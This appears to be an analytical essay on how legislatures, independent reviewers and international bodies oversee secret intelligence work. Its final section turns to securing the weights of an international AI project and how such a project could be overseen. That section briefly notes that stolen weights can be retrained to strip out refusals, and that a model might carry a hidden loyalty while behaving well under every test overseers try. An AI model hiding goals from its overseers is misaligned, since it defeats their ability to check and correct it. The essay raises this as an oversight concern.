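The American committees grew out of a temporary inquiry. In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. The following month the Senate voted 82 to 4 to create a select committee under Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat. In about 15 months it interviewed some 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents. It found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro, and had opened Americans' mail. It also found that the FBI had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself.

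President Ford asked the committee to keep its report on assassination plots secret, but the committee published it in November 1975. The committee's final report, in April 1976, made 96 recommendations. The Senate set up its permanent intelligence committee that year, and the House followed in 1977. In 1978 Congress required the government to get warrants from a special court for intelligence wiretaps inside the United States.

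In January 1976 the House voted not to release the report of a parallel House inquiry under Otis Pike, but someone leaked the text and *The Village Voice* printed it. Officials have cited the episode ever since as a reason not to trust legislators, though it is one of few such leaks.

The Church Committee had advantages that standing committees seldom have. The press had already exposed part of the story, Watergate had weakened the presidency, and the members did not need to maintain a working relationship with the agencies after the inquiry.

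### The Senate study of CIA detention

The largest investigation by a permanent committee examined the CIA's secret prisons, where officers and contractors interrogated terrorism suspects after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Senate committee voted 14 to 1 on 11 March 2009 to begin it. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, later said in a Senate speech reproduced by Lawfare that a small team of investigators had read more than 6.3 million pages of CIA records.

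| Stage | Figure |
|---|---|
| CIA records read | More than 6.3 million pages |
| Full study, approved December 2012 | More than 6,700 pages, with about 38,000 footnotes |
| Published in December 2014 | About 525 pages, with 20 findings |

The public could therefore read roughly one in thirteen of the committee's pages. According to the National Security Archive's *Torture Report Finally Released* (2014), the published part consisted of a summary, a list of findings and a short foreword by Feinstein. In it, the committee wrote that the agency had misled Congress, the president and the Justice Department about how well its methods worked. The full study remains classified, according to Document Afterlives, a project hosted by the City University of New York.

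The summary was published two years after the committee approved it, partly because of an argument over redactions. The committee voted in April 2014 to send the summary for declassification. In August the administration returned it with about 15% of the text blacked out, including the pseudonyms the committee had given CIA officers so that readers could follow each person through the report. Feinstein refused to publish until the two sides agreed on a more readable version.

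The committee also had to read the records on a computer network that the CIA had set up in a building it controlled in northern Virginia. In 2010 CIA personnel removed about 900 documents that they had already given to the investigators. In January 2014 CIA employees searched the part of the network reserved for the committee and read some of the staff's emails, because they suspected that the staff had obtained an internal CIA review that the agency had not meant to share. John Brennan, the CIA's director, at first denied any hacking. The agency's inspector general then found that five employees had gained improper access, and Brennan apologised. A board that the CIA appointed recommended no punishment. The Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone, including the Senate staff, whom a CIA lawyer had reported for a possible crime.

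An overseer who works on the agency's computers lets the agency see which files interest them. The committee could have avoided this by insisting on copies in its own secure offices, but that would have meant a longer fight over access.

KEYT, a Californian television station, reported that six of the seven Republican members dissented from the report and said they had no doubt that the programme had saved lives. They had withdrawn from the study early on, and they also objected that the investigators had interviewed nobody. A criminal inquiry was under way, so CIA officers had reason to stay silent, and the committee relied on cables, emails and transcripts of earlier interviews. The objection is a fair criticism of the study's account of motives, but it matters less for the central finding, which came from comparing what the CIA told outsiders with what its own cables recorded at the time.

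The study cost about $40 million, most of which the CIA spent on contractors who screened documents before the Senate saw them. The study influenced the law on interrogation. In June 2015 the Senate voted 78 to 21 to confine all government interrogators to the methods in the army's field manual, and the rule became law that November.

### The British report on detainees

The British committee investigated its country's part in the same events. In 2007 it reported no evidence that the intelligence services had been complicit in extraordinary rendition, the practice of seizing suspects and moving them between countries without legal process. It had relied largely on what the services told it. In 2011, after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi, researchers in Tripoli found letters showing that MI6 had helped deliver a Libyan dissident, Abdel Hakim Belhaj, to him in 2004.

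When the committee returned to the subject, it had stronger powers under a 2013 law and staff who could examine original files. It read some 40,000 documents and heard about 50 hours of evidence. In its June 2018 report, it counted 232 cases in which British personnel went on supplying questions or intelligence to allies after they knew or suspected mistreatment, and 28 in which they suggested, planned or agreed to rendition operations that others proposed.

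Theresa May, then prime minister, would not let the committee question officers who had been junior at the time. The committee decided it could not hold an authoritative inquiry on those terms and published what it had found. It could count the cases but not establish who had known what, or why officers had carried on.

The same committee reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same services in 2007 and 2018, mainly because it had access to original documents the second time. The refusal of witnesses hampered the 2018 inquiry considerably, but much less than reliance on the services' own account had hampered the 2007 one.

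### Capture, briefings and silence

A common objection is that members come to identify with the agencies because they share the secrets, enjoy the status and may have backed the policies they are now examining. Long service makes this more likely, but it also builds expertise. In 2004 the Senate abolished its committee's eight-year limit on membership because members were leaving just as they became useful.

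The evidence of party loyalty is clearer than the evidence of capture. The Senate committee voted 14 to 1 to begin the CIA study but had split along party lines by the end. When Republicans took control of the Senate in 2015, Richard Burr, the new chair, asked the executive branch to return its copies of the full study, and in 2017 several agencies did. Wills and colleagues warned that members of a governing party may avoid embarrassing it, while opposition members may use their seats to score political points.

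Committee members do not always follow their party. In 2019 the British committee finished a report on Russian interference, but it was not published before that December's general election. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, said the delay seemed to have more to do with the report's conclusions than with protecting secrets. In July 2020 Boris Johnson's government wanted Chris Grayling, a former minister, to chair the new committee, but its members elected another Conservative, Julian Lewis. The party expelled Lewis from its parliamentary group for standing, and the committee published the report within a week of his election.

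The second complaint, that committees know only what officials choose to tell them, is the best supported. The British report of 2007 supports it, as does the Reagan administration's conduct over Iran. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan authorised secret arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA not to inform Congress. The committees learned of the sales ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine reported them. Automatic reporting, such as German law requires, helps because members do not have to know which question to ask, but it does not reveal a programme that officials leave out of the report.

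Committee members also cannot tell voters what they know. In May 2011 Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate committee, warned that Americans would be "stunned" and angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law, but he could not say what the interpretation was. In March 2013 he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at an open hearing whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew this was wrong but could not correct him in public. Three months later the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress ended that bulk collection in 2015.

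Wyden arguably had two ways to make the programme public. The US Constitution protects what legislators say in Congress from prosecution, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But a senator who acted alone would probably lose the committee seat and its access to secrets. Senate rules also let the committee seek a vote to release a secret, but a majority of the committee supported the programme. Wills and colleagues found that some members of Congress avoid reading classified material at all because they fear the penalties for disclosing it.

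A committee's silence about its reasons matters less when it can still change the law. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee persuaded Parliament to narrow a bill that would have exempted the intelligence services from liability for certain offences connected with acts abroad. The services received a limited legal defence instead, according to its *Press Notice* (2025). Voters could read the resulting clause, even if the evidence behind it stayed secret.

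### The committees in 2025 and 2026

The British committee spent much of this period trying to regain control of its office from the Cabinet Office, which sets the committee's staff and budget. The Cabinet Office serves the prime minister and contains some of the intelligence bodies that the committee oversees. The committee's office should have had the equivalent of 15.1 full-time staff and £1.84 million a year. For 2024–25 the Cabinet Office cut this to 9 staff and £1.425 million, although the organisations the committee oversees were spending £3 billion a year more than in 2014. After Parliament dissolved on 30 May 2024 for an election, there was no committee until 16 December.

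In May 2025 Lord Beamish, who chairs the Intelligence and Security Committee, complained publicly that the government had "comprehensively dismantled" the safeguards for the committee's independence, according to The Record's *British intelligence facing ‘oversight crisis’ from government interference*. The committee argued that an overseer should not "sit within, and be beholden to, an organisation which it oversees" (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025). That July it met a prime minister for the first time in over ten years. In April 2026 a minister told Parliament that the Cabinet Office had agreed to the extra money and staff the committee wanted, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026). The committee's money still comes through the Cabinet Office.

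In February 2026, after revelations about leaks by Peter Mandelson, a former minister and ambassador to Washington, the House of Commons passed a motion demanding government papers and gave the Intelligence and Security Committee a role in reviewing them. The committee agreed with the Cabinet Office on a process for considering the documents. On 5 March it examined one document and directed the government to make a proposed redaction, according to its *Press Notice* (2026). This reversed the usual arrangement, in which the government rules on redactions to the committee's reports. Because the committee had read the hidden text and had no embarrassment of its own to conceal, its approval gave the public better reason to trust the redaction than the government's word would have.

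In Washington, access increasingly depended on party. In January 2025 Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, removed Mike Turner, a fellow Republican, as chair of the House intelligence committee. The senior Democrats on the House and Senate intelligence committees said the administration had not told them in advance about the June 2025 strikes on Iran. That October the administration briefed only Republican senators on the legal basis for its attacks on boats that it accused of carrying drugs. Mark Warner, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, called this "indefensible and dangerous". In January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, without advance notice to Congress, and President Trump said that Congress tends to leak. Military strikes fall outside the rules on covert action, so these decisions did not necessarily break those rules, but they show how much the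 American system depends on custom.

In Germany, candidates from the far-right AfD and the Left party failed in 2025 to win the majority they needed to join the intelligence oversight panel, which left the Greens as the only opposition party on it. The other parties regarded some of these candidates as security risks, and the domestic intelligence service was monitoring the AfD. Even so, a majority had decided which of its opponents could examine the intelligence services.

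### The gap in checking shared data

All of these bodies can oversee only their own country's agencies, but intelligence is shared across borders. Privacy International's *Policy briefing* (2018) reported alarming weaknesses in the oversight of intelligence sharing, based on an investigation by 40 non-governmental organisations in 42 countries.

Overseers in Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland each investigated how their own country's intelligence and security services exchanged data about foreign terrorist fighters, and they met regularly to compare methods and findings. Norway's overseer was the EOS Committee, and most of the others were expert boards rather than committees of legislators. They reported their results in a joint statement, which the EOS Committee published as *Strengthening oversight of international data exchange between intelligence and security services*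 (2018).

If the Danish service sends the Dutch service a name, the Danish overseers can check whether Denmark collected it lawfully and had good reason to send it. The Dutch overseers can check what the Dutch service did with it, but neither group can check the whole exchange. None of the five bodies had an explicit legal basis for exchanging data with another overseer, and they exchanged no classified information. They could not discuss the content of agreements between their services even when all of them had read the agreements. Some facts were public in one country and confidential in another.

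The person named may also find that neither of two overseers covers them. Anyone could ask the Danish body to check whether the security service held their data unlawfully, but only residents of Denmark could ask the same about the military intelligence service. Some countries' overseers may review exchanges only if they concern that country's nationals or residents.

The five bodies proposed that overseers should at least be able to discuss the arrangements between their services and, as a further step, share information that the services have already shared with each other. It is hard to object to the second proposal on grounds of secrecy, since both governments already hold the information. But overseers would also exchange their opinions of it, and a government may not want a neighbour to learn that its own watchdog found a mistake. The five bodies asked for changes within the limits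 that national legislators set.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who reviews surveillance, welcomed the statement (IPCO, *Strengthening oversight*, 2018). In March 2019 Joseph Cannataci, then the UN's expert on privacy, told the Human Rights Council that some national laws effectively prevented overseers in two countries from even consulting each other (Scoop, *States must bridge privacy gap in intelligence sharing*, 2019).

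The intelligence services of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) share more with each other than almost any other services do, and far more than their overseers share. The overseers have a standing forum, the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, which brings together inspectors general, commissioners and review agencies, but no legislators. Its members compare methods and look for areas where the law lets them cooperate on reviews and share results. The council cannot inspect a service or demand a document.

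### Could an international body have such a committee?

Wills and colleagues recommended something similar for the EU. They proposed that a permanent sub-committee of the European Parliament's civil liberties committee oversee Europol and its sister agencies. It would have at most 15 members, including substitutes, and full-time staff with security clearance. The same people would oversee the agencies and read their secrets, because members who may read secrets but have no mandate to investigate cannot use what they learn. The agencies would have to send certain papers without being asked, including threat assessments, work plans, information-sharing agreements and spending records.

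They would have kept the sub-committee away from operations. Checking individual files takes time and expertise that legislators lack, and specialist data inspectors already did it. They also thought that some states would share less with Europol if members of the European Parliament scrutinised operations. A legislative committee would judge policy, administration and finances, and take reports from the inspectors on the rest.

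The EU instead created the joint group, which is far larger and has no right to classified information. Wills and colleagues also advised Parliament to stay off the agencies' management boards, because members who had helped make a decision could hardly review it independently afterwards. Whoever held the non-voting seat that the Commission proposed in 2026 would share less of the responsibility, but would still find it awkward to attack a plan they had not objected to when it was discussed.

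Outside the EU there is usually no international parliament to appoint a committee. States could instead send legislators from their own cleared committees, who would already have experience and the trust of at least one government. But if each of 27 member states sent one person, the committee would be almost twice as large as Wills and colleagues recommended, and limiting it to 15 would leave twelve states without a member.

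The members would also start with different rights of access. In the 2011 survey, the Dutch and Belgian review bodies reported unlimited access to material from foreign governments. The German panel reported restrictions on nine of the ten kinds of information covered, and the British committee on all ten. Unless the international body's founding agreement set a common rule, a supplier's right to control its secrets would apply differently to different members.

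National committees get much of their strength from their parliaments, which can cut an agency's budget or change its powers. An international committee would have no parliament behind it. Its members could ask their own legislatures to withhold contributions, but members from the states that pay most would then have the most influence. The founding states could give the committee a say over part of the budget.

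Publishing an international committee's reports would be harder still. The British and American committees each negotiate redactions with one government, but an international committee might have to negotiate with every member state. If each state could remove whatever it disliked, the report would contain only what none of them objected to. The founding agreement could instead let states propose redactions and leave the decision to the committee, as the House of Commons did with the Mandelson papers. States would be more likely to accept this for secrets the international body had created than for those they had shared with it.

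## Independent reviewers who read secrets and report in public

Some governments open their secret files to a cleared reviewer as well as to legislative committees. The reviewer is an independent person or small board that runs no operations and must publish a report. Most reviewers cannot order an agency to do anything, so they have to persuade legislators and the public, who will never see most of the evidence.

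Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is one part-time lawyer with full security clearance. The post dates from the 1970s, and David Anderson held it from 2011 to 2017. The reviewer has no legal power to demand documents, but ministers and the intelligence agencies hand them over by custom. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner has a larger office with its own inspectors and is more involved in daily work. As Anderson explained in a 2023 review for the UK government, judges who work under the commissioner must approve certain kinds of surveillance warrant. The office later inspects how the agencies used those warrants, so it partly checks its own decisions.

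Australia followed the British example in 2010 with an Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, who can summon witnesses and require documents. In the United States, the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 recommended a board inside the executive branch to protect civil liberties (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which has five members who serve six-year terms. At most three may belong to the same party.

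### The Bulk Powers Review

In 2016 the British government asked Parliament to set out more clearly in law the bulk powers of its three intelligence agencies, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. Bulk powers let an agency collect data on many people at once, most of whom it does not suspect of anything. Critics doubted that the agencies needed such powers. Under pressure from the Labour opposition, a parliamentary committee and civil liberties groups, ministers asked Anderson to examine the operational case for four of the powers.

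Anderson (2016) explained in *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* that he could recruit only people who already had security clearance, because he had about two months for the review and vetting for the highest secrets takes around six, or four if the authorities hurry. His technical expert, Bob Nowill, had been GCHQ's director of technology and engineering. He also recruited Gordon Meldrum, who had run intelligence at the National Crime Agency, a user of the intelligence agencies' reports, and Cathryn McGahey, a barrister who had represented suspects' interests in cases that depended on secret evidence.

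The agencies supplied about 60 case studies, and Anderson required them to prove that each power was useful, whatever earlier overseers had concluded. For many cases, the team read the intelligence reports that officers had written at the time. Team members watched analysts run searches and questioned about 85 officials, asking, among other things, whether another method would have produced the same result. Anderson also demanded internal papers on the value of each power, including unhelpful ones. The agencies handed these over unredacted, though some described failures. By early July GCHQ had spent more than 1,340 staff hours on the review and MI5 more than 800.

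In one MI5 case, officers searched large personal datasets to narrow a pool of about 27,000 people to one individual, whose extremist activities they then disrupted. MI6 told the review team that the obvious alternative to using such datasets when recruiting agents was to send an existing agent to confirm someone's identity, which could take weeks and put the agent in danger. It did not claim that it needed the datasets for recruitment.

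The team could not test every case equally well. For bulk interception, it read documents and questioned staff about nine of the 13 cases. It did neither for the other four, although team members knew two of them from earlier work. MI6 sent 24 summaries about personal datasets, and the team examined seven in detail.

| Power | What it allows | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | GCHQ copies traffic from chosen international links and searches it | Just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reports draw on it | Proven |
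| Bulk acquisition | MI5 and GCHQ collect records of who contacted whom, but not what they said | MI5 cases of disrupted terrorism; about 5% of GCHQ's reports, but only one GCHQ case | Proven |
| Bulk personal datasets | All three agencies keep databases that mostly cover people of no interest to them | Daily use, especially at MI5 and MI6 | Proven |
| Bulk equipment interference | GCHQ may hack devices abroad on a large scale | Hypothetical cases, and results from narrower hacking | "Distinct", but not yet proven |

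Nobody had yet used the fourth power, large-scale hacking, so Anderson had no record of its use to examine. He accepted the case for it in principle but called for especially strict scrutiny because it could do lasting damage to networks and devices. Parliament passed all four powers that November.

Anderson's remit did not cover whether the powers were proportionate or whether the safeguards were good enough. Ministers said Parliament should decide those questions. He made one recommendation, for a panel of security-cleared technology experts to advise the commissioner, and Parliament added it to the law.

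### The American board's reports of 2014

The American board investigated two surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden's leaks had exposed. According to Free Government Information, thirteen senators had asked it for an unclassified report so that the public could debate the programmes. In *Statement of David Medine*, the board's chairman, Medine (2014), told a House committee that the board had released its first report on 23 January 2014.

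It dealt with the National Security Agency's (NSA's) bulk collection of phone records, which relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Phone companies delivered the records every day, and the agency kept them for five years. An analyst started from a suspect's number, called a seed, and could look up everyone it had been in contact with, then those people's contacts, and then one step further. The board worked through an example in which every number had 75 new contacts:

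75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers

A single search could therefore bring in the calling records of more than 400,000 phones.

After reading classified files and hearing secret briefings, the oversight board found no case in which the NSA's telephone records programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the United States. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, but he was not planning an attack and the FBI might have found him anyway. According to EPIC's *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014), the board unanimously agreed that the programme had not proved useful in finding unknown terrorists or plots.

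A majority also found the programme unlawful. The Patriot Act allowed the FBI to obtain records relevant to an investigation, and the majority did not accept that nearly every call record in the country could be relevant, or that the law let the NSA collect them. Two members dissented. PCLOB noted in a 2020 report that a secret surveillance court, which normally heard only the government's side, had accepted the opposite reading since 2006.

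In May 2015 a federal appeals court also held that the law did not authorise the programme. A law passed the following month ended bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies, which had to search them when the NSA obtained a court order. The board deserves only part of the credit, because Snowden had made the programme a scandal and President Obama had announced new limits a week before the board's report. Later evidence supported the board's verdict. Its 2020 report found that the replacement programme had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have. The NSA had shut that programme down by then.

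The second report, in July 2014, was more favourable. It covered Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the NSA can make American companies help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad. The board found that more than a quarter of the agency's reports on international terrorism drew on this material. In about 30 of the cases it reviewed, the programme had supplied the first lead to an unknown terrorist or plot.

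The board judged the core of the Section 702 programme lawful but thought that parts of it came close to breaking the Constitution. The agencies also collected Americans' messages to foreign targets and could search them for a particular American without a warrant. The government had never counted how many Americans this affected, so the board could not learn the number even with its security clearances.

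The law changed slowly. In 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, which had worried the board, and Congress banned the practice in 2024. A 2018 law made the FBI get a court order before reading the results of searches about Americans in some ordinary criminal cases. Two board members had wanted a judge to approve searches about Americans in many more cases.

### Two tests of usefulness

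British sceptics cited the telephone report against their own government's plans. Anderson answered that the American programme was too different to be much of a guide to bulk acquisition. The NSA kept records for five years, while the British agencies kept them for one. The Americans searched on about 300 seed numbers in a year, while MI5 made 20,042 applications to use its data in 2015.

The reviewers also set different tests. The American board looked for a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Anderson asked whether a power had made a "significant contribution" to identifying a threat, understanding it or acting on it. He took those stages from a scheme that the agencies wrote at his request. He had good reason to use this test, since several sources usually contribute to a success and much intelligence work takes place before anyone has planned a crime. But a power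 could pass it without changing the outcome of a case. The American board accepted that the phone records had produced some extra leads and had helped to show that certain foreign plots had no link to the United States, so the programme might have passed Anderson's test.

Both reviewers published their tests, so readers without clearance can compare them and decide which they prefer.

### What the job depends on

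| Reviewer | Access to files | Who decides what the public reads | Protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Independent Reviewer | By custom | The reviewer writes the report and a minister must lay it before Parliament | Fixed, renewable term |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Officials must supply what the commissioner needs | The prime minister may remove passages after consulting the commissioner | Dismissal normally requires a vote of both Houses |
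| Australian Monitor | Can summon witnesses and documents | The Monitor prepares a version without secrets, which a minister must table | Term of up to three years; limited grounds for dismissal |
| US board | Legal right to agencies' records | The board, but only the agencies can declassify | Six-year terms, which did not prevent dismissals in 2025 |

Before the Bulk Powers Review, critics such as Liberty had only the short examples that the government had published, which Anderson agreed were too general for outsiders to test. His team could ask for the documents behind a case, but the agencies still chose the cases. The team spent a day at MI5 in 2016, and his report lists six breaches of the rules on personal datasets there. The list doesn't include MI5's practice of keeping surveillance material in computer systems with poor controls on access, copying and deletion. MI5 told the commissioner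 about this in February 2019, and a tribunal ruled in 2023 that the serious failings went back to late 2014. Anderson was judging whether the powers were useful, so he had little cause to inspect how MI5 stored what it collected.

**Technical staff.** Anderson found that even experienced users of secret intelligence, such as police and prosecutors, knew little about how the agencies produced it. Lawyers can tell whether a witness's story is consistent, but they may not know what other searches the witness could have run. The people who do know have often worked for the agency. Anderson defended his choice of Nowill for this reason, calling such knowledge of GCHQ's systems "a rare commodity". For the permanent panel, he wanted people with no current government job or agency contract, but would have accepted former insiders.

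The prime minister had the final say over what Anderson could publish. The agencies checked the draft for errors and secrets and asked for fairly minor changes. Anderson reported no pressure to alter his views. He chose not to add a secret annex because the legislators and voters he was writing for could not have read it. The government published the report without redactions, according to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Bulk Powers Review* (2016). The American board cannot declassify anything itself, so for the Section 702 report it persuaded the intelligence agencies to release more than 100 facts.

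A government that dislikes a reviewer can leave the post empty. In 2014 Australia's government tried to abolish the office of Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, and left it vacant for months after Bret Walker, the first holder, finished his term. Walker had complained that ministers had not responded to his recommendations. The government later dropped the plan and appointed a successor.

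### The dismissals at the American board

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed board members asking them to resign within two days. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten refused, and the White House dismissed them (JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025)). Trump had nominated both in 2018 (the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). Felten was a computer scientist, so the board also lost technical knowledge. The White House dismissed a third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, who did not join the others' lawsuit (Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025)).

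Only one member remained, and the board needs three to do business. LeBlanc told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that it cannot act as a board with fewer. The remaining member said the work went on. Staff can keep reading files, but nobody can vote on a report like the ones from 2014.

The lawsuit was about whether Congress had meant to protect board members from dismissal. The two members pointed out that Congress had set fixed, staggered terms and deleted a phrase saying that members served at the president's "pleasure", according to MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025). But the law did not explicitly require a president to have a reason to dismiss them. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled the dismissals unlawful and ordered the board to reinstate the two men. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the appeals court, suspended that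 order in July. Its judges wrote that the public suffers when a court wrongly shields the president's appointees from presidential oversight. The argument that the board would have no quorum did not persuade them, because the Supreme Court had suspended similar orders despite similar arguments.

Members of Congress (2025) filed a brief supporting the two dismissed members, but in October the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had ruled on a dismissal at the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025)). The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026, and Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* reported that presidents now have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. On 13 November, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James,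 2026) still urged the appeals court to side with the two men. After the June ruling, they seem to have little chance of winning unless the judges treat a board that only advises and reports differently from one that regulates companies.

The dispute affects Congress's decision on whether to renew Section 702. According to *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026), Congress was weighing renewal in November 2026 while a court ruling on the programme was 72 days overdue for release. In 2014 legislators could read the board's account of how the programme worked and where it went too far, but the board is now too weakened to give them an updated one.

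The European Commission had also relied on the board. In 2023 it counted the board among the safeguards when it decided that companies could send Europeans' personal data to the United States. The Commission has no say in whether the board keeps its members.

### International reviewers and states' files

The nearest international equivalents depend on states for their evidence. The UN Ombudsperson reviews requests from people to be removed from the Security Council's ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions list. A listing freezes a person's assets and bans them from travelling. According to the UN, the Ombudsperson gathers information from the person and from states, then reports to the Security Council's sanctions committee. The office had accepted 111 petitions by 28 March 2024 (UN Ombudsperson, 2024).

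States often base a listing on intelligence that the Ombudsperson has no right to see, so the office has to negotiate access with each government separately. The UN Ombudsperson (2016) reported a formal agreement with Austria and looser arrangements with 16 other states. Canada later became the seventeenth state with a looser arrangement (UN Ombudsperson). Nearly all of these states are in Europe or the English-speaking world, but much of the evidence about the people on the list comes from elsewhere. Even a state with an arrangement does not have to hand over a particular file.

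A state that withholds its evidence risks the removal of someone it wants to keep on the list. The Ombudsperson can assess only the material that states provide, and since 2011 a recommendation to remove someone takes effect unless the whole committee votes against it or a member refers the case to the Security Council. This gives governments a reason to share their evidence that an overseer relying on goodwill alone could not give them.

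Interpol's Commission for the Control of Files has a firmer right of access, but to less material. It checks the data that national police forces circulate through Interpol, including red notices, which ask police worldwide to find and provisionally arrest someone. Under its statute, the commission may read everything in Interpol's information system, and Interpol must delete data if the commission orders it to. The prosecutor's file, however, stays in the country that asked for the notice. The commission can ask that country's national police bureau for more, but the bureau may send only a summary.

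The commission must also consult the country that supplied the data before showing it to the person concerned. That country can ask for secrecy on grounds such as national security or a continuing investigation. Even if it gives no good reason, the commission keeps the data secret, but may take the refusal into account when it decides the case. The supplier can therefore veto disclosure, as it can at Europol.

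### Approval that the public cannot check

A government may gain more from a favourable review than the reviewer intended. Anderson had stressed that he was not asked whether the bulk powers were desirable. The UK government's *Review of bulk powers published* (2016) welcomed his findings, and the newspaper article *UK terror-law watchdog has given a green light to powers* (Watts, 2016) presented the powers as approved. Liberty (2016) had cautiously welcomed the decision to commission the review, though it had earlier warned that ministers had set Anderson an impossible task.

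Judges without access to the files also relied on Anderson's findings. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights cited his work when it accepted that bulk interception was valuable. But in 2021 its Grand Chamber ruled that Britain's earlier interception system, however useful, had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had approved the warrants. The judges could reach that conclusion from published law, so the secrecy of Anderson's evidence did not protect the system from challenge.

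A reviewer's approval is more credible if the reviewer has also refused it in other cases. The American board refused it over phone records. Anderson told the government in an earlier review, in 2015, that it had not made a sufficiently compelling case for forcing companies to keep records of customers' internet connections.

The complaint that reviewers hear mostly from insiders is harder to answer. William Binney, a former NSA technical director, argued that bulk collection buried analysts in data and had cost lives. Anderson put this to GCHQ and concluded that Binney was wrong about GCHQ's methods, citing its internal papers and the consistent accounts of the 55 people his team had met there. He had also consulted campaigners, academics and former insiders, and put many of their points to the agencies. But these outsiders could not see the documents, so they could not tell him when an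 answer was incomplete.

He also recognised that a few success stories cannot show how useful a power is overall, and asked the agencies about failures. None of them counted the searches of the personal datasets that produced nothing. He could confirm that the agencies had used the datasets to solve particular cases, but not how often the datasets helped.

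## What an international AI project would keep secret

No international AI project exists, but several authors have designed one in enough detail to show what it would keep secret. The United States instead has a voluntary national accord, which President Trump and six American companies signed in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president did not want to cooperate with Beijing on AI safety.

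### The proposals

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure facility for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely described as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Member states would ban training a model elsewhere with more than a set amount of computing, for which the paper suggests 10²⁴ operations. MAGIC's sensitive systems would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that takes up the plan, proposes both closed facilities and "democratic oversight".

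The research group Forethought prefers a commercial model. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that businesses will be the main users of AGI, so the Manhattan Project and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, are poor guides. Intelsat was an international organisation that built and owned the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author presents as work in progress, names nine likely founders: the Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. The project would hire companies to develop the AI, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for its data centres.

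"CERN for AI" is a looser label. Kettmaier's *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca* (2026) uses it for shared European infrastructure and asks who would own and govern it. *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026), by the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos, uses it for a response by scientists to AI's effect on their work. Neither plan is for a secret laboratory building the most capable models. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results and stay out of military work, so a body that guarded model weights would have little in common with it except shared funding.

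### Model weights

Model weights differ from most secrets because they are the capability itself rather than a description of something else. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, and can train it further to remove the refusals its makers built in. Police can move an informant whose name has been stolen, but changing every password at the project would not stop a stolen copy of the weights from working.

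Someone can also steal an AI model's weights by copying them, which leaves the originals in place. IAEA inspectors can detect a loss of uranium by comparing opening and closing stocks, but a similar check would not reveal that weights had been copied. The project would have to catch the copying as it happened or find traces of it in its logs.

Overseers seldom need a copy of the model's weights, because people can learn little from reading the numbers. They do need to run their own tests on the model and confirm that the project's staff use the same one. Technical proofs might confirm the match without revealing the weights. Without these checks, overseers have to accept the project's account of what its model can do. Looking for a hidden loyalty could require deeper access, since a model might behave well in every conversation an overseer thought to try.

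The standard scale for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
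| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber services |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state services |

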